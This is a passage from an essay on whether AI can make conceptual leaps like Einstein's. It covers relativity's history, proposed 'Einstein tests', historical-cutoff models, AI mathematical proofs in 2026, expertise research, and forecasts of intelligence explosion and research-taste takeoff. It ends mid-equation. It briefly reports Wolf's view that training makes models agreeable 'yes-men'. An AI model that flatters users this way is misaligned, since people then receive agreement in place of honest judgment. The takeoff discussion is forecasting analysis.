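Here t and x are the time and place of an event for one observer, t′ is the event's time for a second observer moving at speed v relative to the first, and c is the speed of light. Lorentz treated t′ as a mathematical aid and believed only the ether's time was real. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré corrected Lorentz's equations, proposed that no experiment could reveal motion through the ether, and described how observers could set distant clocks by exchanging light signals.

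In 1905 Einstein derived the same equation by assuming that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at constant speed, and that everyone measures the same speed of light. He took t′ to be "time plain and simple", in the words of *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026). At 60% of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so a moving clock records eight hours while ten pass for a stationary observer. Lorentz's equations also give eight hours. Einstein's advance was a simpler interpretation of the equations, without an ether or a "true" time.

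General relativity took another eight years of work, which Zahavy describes using the historian John Norton's account. In 1907, while writing a review article on relativity for the physicist Johannes Stark, Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would feel no weight. He later called this the "happiest thought" of his life. Conversely, someone in a closed lift accelerating through empty space would feel heavy, and dropped objects would appear to fall as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally, which physicists call the equivalence principle.

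This was the closest thing to a flash of insight in the story, but it was far from a theory. By 1912 Einstein had used the principle to argue that gravity bends light and slows clocks. He then realised that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, which Bernhard Riemann and other mathematicians had worked out decades earlier. Einstein did not know this mathematics, so he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help. Grossmann found the right mathematical object and derived equations very close to the final ones, but he and Einstein rejected them. They had made a mistake about what a weak, unchanging gravitational field looks like, so they thought the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak.

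In 1913 they published ten complicated equations with no clear geometrical meaning, and Einstein spent two years trying to justify them. Mercury's orbit drifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory can explain, and the 1913 equations accounted for only 18. Einstein also found that they failed for rotation and that his argument for their uniqueness was wrong. He went back to the approach he had abandoned. The mathematician David Hilbert was by then working on the same problem, and in November 1915 Einstein submitted a paper every week for four weeks. The third gave Mercury's orbit correctly, and the fourth contained the final equations:

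Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy that produce it.

### How the work came to look solitary

Einstein's writing helped hide this history. Giacomini (2026), in *Gibbs and Einstein in 1902*, notes that the 1905 paper on special relativity cites no earlier work. Einstein did not mention Poincaré in his popular book of 1917, his 1919 article for The Times or his 1940 address on the foundations of physics. In 1953 he wrote a tribute to Lorentz that left out Lorentz's groundwork for special relativity. He also wrote in 1933 that "there is no logical path" to the basic laws of physics, "only intuition".

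Einstein's memory was not always reliable either. In 1949 he wrote that he had developed his early work on heat and molecules without knowing what Ludwig Boltzmann and Josiah Willard Gibbs had already published. But his letters from before that work praise Boltzmann's writings. Giacomini found that Basel's university library received Gibbs's book on 10 April 1902, eleven weeks before a journal received Einstein's first paper on the subject. Giacomini claims only that Einstein could have read it.

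These omissions matter to the debate about AI because the main evidence for Einstein's leap is his own recollection. Giacomini's evidence concerns Einstein's debts to other people, so it gives no reason to think that the insight of 1907 never happened. But since Einstein left his predecessors out of the story, he may well have left out some of the steps in his own thinking too. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, comes close to acknowledging this in a published conversation (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), where he says that the great leaps come "seemingly out of the blue" when we look back on them.

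### Wolf's obedient students

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, was a straight-A student who could predict his exam questions. When he began a doctorate, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who struggled to invent anything that wasn't already in a book. In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), he argues that AI has the same weakness. He thinks it is a mistake to imagine Einstein as a scaled-up version of a student who is good at answering questions, because great scientists ask new ones and doubt what their teachers told them. He expects "a country of yes-men on servers" rather than Amodei's country of geniuses.

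Wolf's historical examples are weaker than his argument. He says Copernicus put the Sun at the centre against all the knowledge of his day, but Copernicus cited ancient authors who thought the Earth moved. Wolf also mentions that Einstein failed his first university entrance exam, but Einstein was sixteen, about two years younger than the usual candidate, and did very well in mathematics and physics. Lubinski and Benbow followed mathematically precocious children and found that those with the highest test scores were the most likely to publish research and obtain patents later. Doing well in exams is clearly not enough for a great discovery, but the two tend to go together.

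Wolf's argument is mostly about how companies train and test their models. Companies want helpful assistants, so they reward agreement, and they measure progress with hard questions that already have answers. Wolf thinks models could do better if developers rewarded them for questioning what they had learned. On his view, obedience is a result of training and not a permanent limit.

Wolf is also clear about what would change his mind. In early 2025 he already expected AI to produce a proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, but said this would not be enough. In 2016 AlphaGo surprised experts with move 37 of a Go game, which Wolf regards as an excellent solution to a problem the rules already defined. He said the equivalent of a great discovery would be inventing Go, and he repeated the comparison a few months later, according to Fortune (2025). In mathematics, it would be connecting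 unrelated fields to open up a new area of research.

### Zahavy's three kinds of reasoning

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tries to say exactly what AI lacks. He uses a distinction by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who explained it with a bag of beans:

- Deduction applies a rule. All the beans in this bag are white and these beans are from the bag, so they are white.
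- Induction finds a rule. These beans are from the bag and they are white, so perhaps all the beans in the bag are white.
- Abduction finds an explanation. All the beans in the bag are white and these beans are white, so perhaps they came from the bag.

Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abduction that produces a new theory. He argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because Newton's theory already worked so well. An AI that improves by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce. The only known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers explained it by supposing that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury.

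Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because deduction has to start from assumptions. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's assumptions, and that it might avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two years. The missing step is the equivalence principle, which Einstein reached by imagining what falling feels like, while a language model can work only with words. Zahavy therefore hopes for "world models", AI systems that simulate an environment in which an AI can act, for example by cutting the lift's cable and observing what happens.

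This argument defines abduction too broadly. A doctor who infers a disease from symptoms is using abduction in Peirce's sense, and Microsoft's diagnostic system did this better than general doctors on very difficult cases. Zahavy himself says that existing puzzle tests measure abduction from a few examples. His claim is plausible only for the rarer kind of abduction, in which the explanation is a new law of nature.

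The shortage of prediction errors is also less of an obstacle than it looks. Einstein noticed a conflict between Newton's theory, in which gravity acts instantly at any distance, and special relativity, in which no influence can travel faster than light. Zahavy grants that an AI could find such a contradiction in the scientific literature, but replies that finding it is different from knowing how to resolve it. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström's example supports this point. He resolved the same conflict with a simpler theory, which wrongly predicted that gravity does not bend light.

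It is much less certain that the repair required physical sensation. Newton had already written in the *Principia* that bodies that all undergo the same acceleration move relative to one another as they would without it. A reader with no body could have wondered what that implied about gravity. Einstein may have needed to imagine the fall, but that does not show every possible discoverer would have to.

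Zahavy's claim would be false if a model trained only on text proposed a new physical principle of this kind. A mathematical proof by such a model wouldn't easily refute the claim, because he allows that the model may succeed at deduction and limits his proposal about simulation to the physical sciences.

### The Einstein test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Hassabis proposed training a model only on knowledge up to 1911 and asking whether it could discover general relativity, as Einstein did, according to Zhang (2026) in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. He regards this as a test of general AI.

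Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. Unless the testers removed his papers, a model with a 1911 cutoff would start with the idea that Zahavy thinks AI cannot come up with. It would still need to find the right geometry and the final equations. That would be a tremendous achievement, but Zahavy already thinks AI could plausibly do it. A cutoff at the beginning of 1907 would be a better test of the leap.

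A more detailed version of the Einstein test has four stages:

1. The developers submit the AI's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough without telling the developers, and assembles everything people knew before it.
3. The testers direct the AI to a problem that scientists of the time had not solved, taking care not to hint at the answer.
4. Human assistants supply the results of any experiment that was possible at the time.

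The AI passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or better. It fails if it gives up or insists on a wrong answer.

The third stage gives the AI some of what Wolf thinks it lacks, because someone else has chosen the question. The pass mark is also harder to apply than it sounds, because the committee would have to judge interpretations as well as equations. If an AI rediscovered Lorentz's equations and kept the ether, its theory would make the same predictions as special relativity, so it might pass on formal equivalence while missing what was new in Einstein's version.

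Failing the test would not necessarily mean much, since nearly every physicist alive in 1907 also failed to discover general relativity. Passing would be far more informative, if the answer hadn't leaked into the training data.

### Models that have read only old books

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made one of the first attempts. He trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that later led to quantum theory and relativity, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers was that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets. But Zhang reports that the model mostly failed, usually imitating the language of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were connected.

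Hla also told the model about the accelerating lift, and it still did not find general relativity. He had supplied the leap himself, so an inability to make leaps can't fully explain the failure, and the model was simply weak. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several historical models on multiple-choice school science questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

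| Model | Dates of training text | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | Before 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | Before 1931 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count roughly measures its size. Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder questions. Luo and colleagues point out that it would have had trouble with some of the modern wording, so the scores may understate its knowledge. Even so, they give little reason to expect the model to discover relativity.

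Historical models are weak partly because little old text is available in digital form. Luo and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens for TypewriterLM, almost all from books. Talkie's developers used 260 billion and say in *Introducing talkie* that they know of no larger historical model, though they plan one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 300 times as many as were collected for TypewriterLM.

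Later knowledge also leaks into the training data. Talkie's data should contain nothing from after 1930, but the model correctly names the American president in 1936 and can sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Libraries add modern stamps and catalogue notes to old books, and some documents have the wrong date. Developers can introduce more leaks when they train a model to hold a conversation, because they usually use examples written by modern people or AI. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers built from the words of a source passage written before 1913, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A single sentence about curved space could spoil a test about relativity. Strict cleaning makes the test fairer, but it leaves less text to train on and so produces a weaker model.

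Another approach is to use a modern model and disguise the history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an October 2026 test in which an open model with 20 billion parameters had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory, as Einstein did with Lorentz's equations. Three pairs of explanations came from the history of science, and the researchers made up the other two. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names in place, but only 48% of the time, no better than chance, after the researchers replaced every name.

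Relativity was the exception. The model scored 100% on it with or without names, presumably because the square root in Lorentz's equation makes it recognizable. Excluding relativity, the model scored only about 35% on the disguised pairs. The researchers conclude that it behaved as though it was recalling the answers rather than judging them. This explanation fits the historical cases well, but the model also scored 83% on the invented pairs when they had names, and it could not have read a history of those. Meaningful names may help a model to reason as well as to remember. The model was also small by the standards of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about the best systems.

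A cleaner way to prevent recall is to test AI in worlds with invented laws of nature. ARIA, a British government research agency, placed an AI scientist called Albert in five simulated worlds, where it had to run experiments to work out hidden rules that differ from Earth's. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports that the best models improved sharply over six months, although their success varied a good deal between subjects such as chemistry and ecology. The models could not have learned the answers beforehand, so the improvement is evidence that AI can find unfamiliar rules. But Albert could gather as much data as its budget allowed, so its task was more like Kepler's than Einstein's. Kepler found the rules of planetary motion in a large set of observations.

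Even with plenty of data, a model can predict well without finding the underlying law. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. Zhang reports that the model produced a different wrong law for each system.

### What AI proved in 2026

Most attempts to recreate old discoveries have used small models. The largest systems have made new discoveries in mathematics, and those answers could not have leaked into their training data because nobody had them yet.

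In May 2026 an AI disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Mullainathan called the result genuine conceptual progress. He said the AI introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than relying on brute force. But it also combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, and he saw nothing like an Einsteinian breakthrough from an apparently unrelated direction. The result does not fit easily with Wolf's image of AIs as yes-men, since the AI had to conclude that Erdős was wrong.

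Larger results followed in November. A research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The theorem limits the advantage of quantum computers. It shows that an ordinary computer can answer a yes-or-no question on most random inputs without needing exponentially more looks at the data than a quantum computer. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists who posed the conjecture, wrote on his blog that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. So the proof was not just a calculation too large for people to follow.

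In the same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Their method takes time proportional to the number of possible links and makes no random choices. Since 1995, researchers had known how to reach that speed only by using random choices. Khanna and his co-authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and described their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying. This is strong testimony, because people who publish a famous result have reason to claim more credit.

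A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, also came out in November. The hypothesis is a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. One part of Wolf's 2025 argument is now out of date, his claim that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts.

Some records needed no new idea. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how plentiful its fractional solutions are. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine reported in November that the searches used a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. They took that technique further but left open the main question, which is whether ranks have any limit.

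### New ideas and old ones

General relativity, like the AI proofs, looks like a combination of existing ideas when its history is told in the same detail. Einstein joined Riemann's geometry to the equivalence principle and to a field theory modelled on electromagnetism, and each of these had roots in earlier work. Mullainathan describes the Erdős proof as having some new abstractions and many borrowed ideas, and that description would fit general relativity quite well if "small-scale" were left out.

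The difference in scale still matters. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into three groups: new solutions and predictions, new equations, and new mathematical frameworks such as calculus. It lists AI examples of the first two, including protein structures and a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but puts a question mark under new frameworks.

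Another difference is who chose the problem. Erdős, Riemann, and Aaronson and Ambainis had each stated exactly what they wanted proved or disproved. Nobody had asked Einstein to extend relativity to accelerating observers, and Max Planck reportedly advised him against it. The 2026 proofs are therefore strong evidence that AI can find new ideas for solving a problem, but weak evidence that it can tell which new problems are worth years of work.

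Choosing a good theory is harder than proposing many, because a bad theory can pass a reasonable-looking test. In an extreme example, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* describes every possible state of each of 129 chaotic systems by the number zero. This description predicts its own future perfectly, since zero is always followed by zero, and it passed a standard test on 124 of the systems. An AI that searched for the simplest self-consistent theory might choose this one and learn nothing. To reject it, the researchers had to add a second test of whether the description preserved anything worth knowing about the system.

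More hopefully, the same researchers examined eight new concepts in the development of the Standard Model, physicists' theory of particles and forces, and found that at least four began with a problem of logical consistency and no new measurement. Physicists proposed the charm quark, for instance, because it would cancel out certain processes that the theory otherwise predicted but nobody had observed. A theorist could reach such ideas by asking what would have to exist for the mathematics to work, even though they look like leaps in hindsight. AI that can prove difficult theorems may be well suited to that kind of search, even if it never comes up with a thought experiment like Einstein's about a man falling off a roof.

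Physicists have known for decades that general relativity and quantum theory conflict, much as Newton's gravity and special relativity did in 1907. An AI that resolved the conflict with a new framework would satisfy Wolf and refute Zahavy, and no books would have to be withheld from it, because no one has found the answer. But the AI's answer would be hard to check. Einstein could test his equations against Mercury's orbit within days, while most effects of quantum gravity are far too small for any existing instrument to detect.

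## Can a great enough mind succeed with little data and little effort?

Applied to AI, the belief that genius takes little effort becomes the expectation that a clever enough system could work out most of science by thought alone, with few experiments and little delay. This assumes that the system needs both little effort and little data, but using less data can take more effort, because someone with very little evidence may have to think about it for much longer. Research on human experts is mostly about effort rather than data, which is the main subject of the arguments about superintelligence.

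### How much practice explains

In 1993 the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues asked 30 violin students in West Berlin how much they had practised alone in each year of their lives. The ten whose teachers thought they could become international soloists had averaged 7,410 hours by the age of 18. Ten merely good students had averaged 5,301 hours, and ten who would probably become music teachers had averaged 3,420. The researchers concluded that they could explain expert performance without assuming that inborn talent is scarce. The behaviourist John Watson had similarly written in 1930 that harder practice was probably the best explanation "even for genius".

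Ericsson used the term "deliberate practice" for the most effective kind of work. Ericsson and Harwell (2019) describe what it requires in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*. A teacher finds something the student can improve, sets a clear goal and chooses an exercise for reaching it. The student then repeats the exercise, using immediate feedback to correct each attempt. Playing through favourite pieces is not deliberate practice. The writer Malcolm Gladwell turned the violin study into a popular rule that 10,000 hours of practice make an expert. Ericsson said there was no set number, and estimated that winners of international piano competitions had practised for about 25,000 hours.

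Macnamara and two colleagues (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, tested the theory by combining 88 studies of 11,135 people. They asked how much of the difference between people's performance goes with differences in practice, which is the square of the correlation:

Share of variation explained = correlation²

Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, give corrected results in which practice explained 14% of the variation in performance overall: 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sport, 5% in education and 1% in professions. The figure for professions is the least reliable, since it comes from only 321 people. They also give the example of a chess club in Buenos Aires, where practice explained 18% of the variation in members' ratings, and the players who became masters had needed anywhere from 3,016 to 23,608 hours to reach that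 level.

Ericsson and Harwell objected that most of the 88 studies had counted activities that were not deliberate practice. When they kept only the studies that met their criteria, practice explained 29% of the variation, or 61% after they corrected for measurement error. The standard correction works like this:

Corrected share = observed share ÷ (reliability of practice measure × reliability of performance measure)

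A correction is reasonable, because people don't accurately remember how long they practised at age nine. But turning 29% into 61% requires the product of the two reliabilities to be about 0.48, so the result depends heavily on how unreliable one assumes the measures to be. Hambrick and colleagues also complain that Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some he had earlier cited in support of his theory and some he had written himself.

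Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the violin study in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* and found a weaker result. They interviewed 39 students in Cleveland, and the interviewers did not know which group each student belonged to. By age 18 the best violinists had averaged 8,224 hours of practice and the good ones 9,844, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups had practised far more than the least accomplished students, who averaged 4,558 hours. Group differences accounted for 26% of the variation in practice, compared with 48% in the original study.

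These percentages don't measure how much practice a person needs. If every violinist had practised for exactly 10,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though none of them could have played without it. Even the player who reached master level quickest in the chess study had practised the equivalent of three hours a day for nearly three years. Experts need thousands of hours of practice and also differ greatly in how much they gain from each hour, so people who prefer naturals to strivers are wrong to treat talent and practice as alternatives.

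At the very top, more practice may go with less success. Güllich, Barth and colleagues reviewed data on 34,839 leading scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (2025). The very best had usually made slower early progress than those just below them, and had practised less in their own field and more in others. World-class athletes had on average spent nine years of their youth playing two other sports. Nobel laureates were cited less than unsuccessful nominees early in their careers but overtook them later.

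Early fame may help scientists get nominated, which would weaken the comparison with nominees. The nominees who never won could then include many whose early work had attracted more attention than it deserved. Early promise also has some predictive value. Young athletes who reach an international junior championship are 49 times as likely as other young athletes to reach a senior one, but they are so few that most senior competitors come from the rest. The review still counts against the folk picture of the prodigy, who is ahead from the start and gets to the top by the shortest route.

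### Three frames of a falling apple

Today's language models learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so they aren't evidence that a great mind could manage with little data. The best-known argument that it could is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), set in a world where the average person has an IQ of 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is an Einstein. The stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and each change gives astronomers one bit of information. The flickering stops after about a month and a half, when they have 4,194,304 bits. It takes the world's physicists and cryptographers years to work out that the message is a picture from a universe with different physics. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, which for the aliens sending them are successive frames of a video.

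Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame, perhaps not as its favourite theory but as "a hypothesis under direct consideration". It might even guess the theory from one frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

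He measures efficiency against Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. Imagine every computer program that could have produced the data so far. Each program is a theory of the world, and shorter programs get more weight:

Starting weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

A program that is ten bits shorter than another therefore starts 1,024 times as probable. As data arrive, the method throws out every program that gets them wrong and uses the rest to predict what comes next. No real computer could do this, because there are infinitely many programs to run. But the method shows how far data could go in principle. On average, each new bit eliminates at most half of the remaining probability, so a theory that takes 10,000 bits to write down might need only about 10,000 bits of ideal evidence to establish it. A single frame from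 a cheap webcam contains over seven million bits (640 × 480 pixels at 24 bits each).

But most of those bits will have nothing to do with gravity. Yudkowsky concedes that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias used the same point to argue that an AI could not deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock, because many alien species could have filmed the same rock. Another commenter replied that the argument showed a failure of imagination.

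### Do the frames tell the theories apart?

A computational physicist who writes as titotal has made the most thorough case against the claim about the apple. Two frames show that the apple has moved, and a third shows that its speed has changed, so an AI could begin to suspect acceleration but could not tell what was causing it. The ground might push or pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be inside an accelerating spaceship. Either theory is simpler than Newton's, which requires an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple.

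Seeing two apples fall would make Newton's theory seem less plausible, since they would fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. If they each weighed 100 grams and floated half a metre apart in empty space, their gravity would move each of them only about a millionth of a millimetre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of this, which does not affect the argument.) On Earth, a gentle breeze would push them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls, a very delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

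Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's would be harder still. Near the Earth's surface the two differ by less than one part in a billion, so over a fall of one metre their predictions differ by less than a millionth of a millimetre. A webcam pixel might cover a whole millimetre. The consequence is easiest to see in the rule for comparing two programs:

Odds after the data = 2^(difference in length) × (probability of the data under the first ÷ probability under the second)

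Suppose Newton's program is 100 bits shorter than Einstein's. It starts out about 10³⁰ times as probable, and it stays that way if both theories predict the same three frames. One hundred bits is about a dozen letters of ordinary text, so a slight difference in simplicity could leave relativity with almost no probability. But a hundred bits of relevant evidence would close the gap.

Defenders of the claim reply that Newton's theory may not be simpler. Einstein's equation is very short when written in the language of curved geometry, which a superintelligence might find as natural as we find straight lines. Counting symbols can't settle this, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. But titotal has the stronger argument about an AI that has seen only an apple. Einstein's theory was attractive in 1915 because it reconciled gravity with special relativity, and three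 frames of a falling apple give no reason to believe in special relativity.

Besides the fall, the frames show shadows, highlights and perhaps drops of water that bend the light. An AI might work from these to a theory of light, then to special relativity, and then to gravity. This route is at least closer to the one physicists took. However, a webcam records only the total red, green and blue light at each point, not a full spectrum, and a still picture does not show that light has a finite speed.

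The other common reply is that Yudkowsky never said the AI would believe general relativity, only that it would consider it. His wording supports this, since he allows that Newtonian mechanics might be the dominant hypothesis. titotal thinks this reading makes the claim uninteresting, because a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the right equations. This is a little unfair. One of titotal's own alternatives, the accelerating spaceship, is Einstein's thought experiment about the lift. An AI that noticed that gravity and a spaceship's acceleration would produce the same video would have taken the first step towards general relativity from very little data.

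The modest version of the claim may well be true, but it does not give the AI much it could use. An AI that had thought of general relativity and a million other theories would not know which one to rely on when building a satellite navigation system. titotal makes this point by asking readers to study two pictures, one of an apple and one of some grass, and then revealing that both are computer graphics made without any law of gravity.

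Yudkowsky's own story gives titotal some support. After years of work on the first picture, the physicists have two leading theories and cannot choose between them until the stars flicker again. The first 128 bits of the new message then eliminate one theory, and the third picture forces a major change to the other. The story also doesn't support the idea of effortless genius, since almost the entire brainpower of the Earth works on the message for decades. These people need less data because they think extremely hard, and the ideal method that Yudkowsky compares them with would need infinite computation.

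### What holds intelligence back

A real AI would have far more than three frames to work with, as titotal acknowledges, so the practical question is what would slow it down. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would solve every scientific problem within days, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". Borrowing from economics, he argues that more intelligence may add little to a project that is short of something else, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes.

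Amodei names five things that could limit what intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where clever people have produced many theories but lack the measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic. Laws, habits and institutions slow progress, as clinical trials do, sometimes for good reasons. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

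Chaos is the easiest of these to put into numbers. In a chaotic system, small errors grow by doubling, so better measurements extend a forecast very slowly:

Extra forecast time = doubling time × log₂(improvement in precision)

If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Thinking harder about the old measurements would add even less.

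Slow experiments are a less rigid limit, because a better researcher may need fewer of them. In a simplified form:

Time to a result = thinking time ÷ speed of thought + rounds of experiment × time per round

A ten-year project might consist of four years of thinking and six year-long experiments, done one after another. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would still need just over six years, because the experiments would take as long as before. If it also chose its experiments so well that it needed only two, it would finish in just over two years. Choosing better experiments would save four years, slightly more than faster thinking would, and something like genius would matter in making those choices.

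Amodei is optimistic for a similar reason. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. His best example is CRISPR, a gene-editing method derived from bacterial immune systems. Biologists knew of the bacterial sequences in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn them into a tool. He expects AI to get around the other limits over time too, by inventing methods that replace animal experiments or by improving clinical trials.

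The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists had seen the repeated sequences in the 1980s but did not know what they were for, and no experiment showed that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007. Part of the delay was therefore due to a lack of data. But in 2005, several groups searching existing databases noticed that pieces of the sequences matched the DNA of known viruses. This was an important clue, and a tireless reader might have found it sooner.

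Simulation can also replace some experiments, although somebody has to know enough to build the simulator. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, often gives in minutes an answer that used to take months in a laboratory. It learned to do this from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over half a century. It could then save many further experiments, but it could not have worked without the earlier ones.

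### Does invention have turning points?

The journalist Timothy Lee thinks people overestimate what a superintelligence could do because they have seen too many films. His 2024 article in Understanding AI, *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, uses *The Imitation Game* as an example. In the film, Alan Turing has a sudden idea in a bar, runs back to a machine that he and about six colleagues have built, and breaks the German codes within minutes. In fact, cryptographers already knew the idea, Turing's real contributions were more sophisticated, and thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park. The Wright brothers' 1903 flight likewise came in the middle of years of difficult work.

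Lee sees the same plot in Bostrom's account of a fast takeoff through self-improvement. He argues that self-improvement had already begun by 2024 without any sudden leap. Meta's paper on its Llama 3.1 models mentions more than 30 uses of earlier Llama models to select or produce training data. Meta's human workforce also grew, from about 170 people credited for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. Lee expected AI to gradually write more of its successors' code, with no clear moment when it took over.

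Lee has been right on that last point so far. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and nobody can name the day this became true. But the history of human inventions is limited evidence about an inventor that works faster than humans and without rest. One of Lee's readers objected that self-improvement becomes the dominant force only when AI takes over the last few jobs that still need people. If so, progress before then would look gradual whatever came next.

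Gradual work can also lead to a sudden change. Physicists and engineers worked for years toward the first nuclear reactor, and then one afternoon in December 1942 their pile of uranium and graphite in Chicago began to sustain a chain reaction. Lee's examples show that inventors rarely succeed suddenly, but they don't rule out a threshold like this one. AI might have one if its help with research grew large enough.

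### A wrong answer in the laboratory

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains why AI has moved faster in mathematics than in medicine. For many mathematical problems, a computer can check a proposed solution using almost no resources, so an AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the best. In biomedicine, each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative". A result may take weeks and still not show whether the AI's idea was wrong or the experiment went badly.

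Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (October 2026) describes a test that illustrates this in the laboratory. According to Zhang, AI agents designed molecules, had a liquid-handling robot test them, read the results and planned the next round. Software called VERID kept an up-to-date digital copy of the workbench, including the position of the robot's arm and the amount of liquid in each well. Before each run, it checked for mistakes such as collisions or drawing liquid from an empty well.

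In one experiment, the agents were looking for molecules that would recognise myoglobin, a protein found in muscle. They concluded they had found a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that it was not really recognising myoglobin. The agents changed their design rules, and the next round went better.

As in the apple example, more thought about the first set of results probably could not have exposed the mistake, because those results fitted both a molecule that worked and one that only appeared to. A more capable system would probably have included the control from the start, as a careful biologist does, and saved the laboratory a round of work. So intelligence could have reduced the number of experiments, though not to zero. This is only one anecdote, from the company that built the system. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review the molecules,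 check the plans and supervise the robot.

Other laboratories are also automating research. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies brewer's yeast. It poses biological questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the results with very little human help. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports on robots that work around the clock on everything from battery chemistry to cancer therapies, though the title suggests that they still need some human help.

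Yeast is convenient for a fast mind to study because a well-fed culture doubles in about an hour and a half. In patients, though, directly testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years takes ten years, however clever the researcher. An AI might find something in the blood after a month that predicts the outcome, but someone would have to show that the prediction holds over the full ten years before anyone could rely on it. The AI's best hope of avoiding that wait would be old frozen blood samples from people whose later health was already on record.

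## How does a takeoff model put a number on genius?

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them, which can save more time than thinking faster. This matters as much at AI companies as in biology, because testing a new way to train a model takes a lot of expensive computing power. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, calls skill at choosing experiments "research taste". It expects better research taste to be the main cause if AI ever improves itself at runaway speed. To forecast takeoff, the group has to estimate how much more research taste the best researchers have than ordinary ones.

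### How better taste leads to better AI

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides progress into three stages. In the first, AI takes over all the coding at a leading AI company. In the second, its research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, and the company no longer needs human researchers. In the third, this superhuman AI researcher keeps improving AI until it reaches superintelligence or progress stalls.

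Three equations connect taste to progress:

Research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

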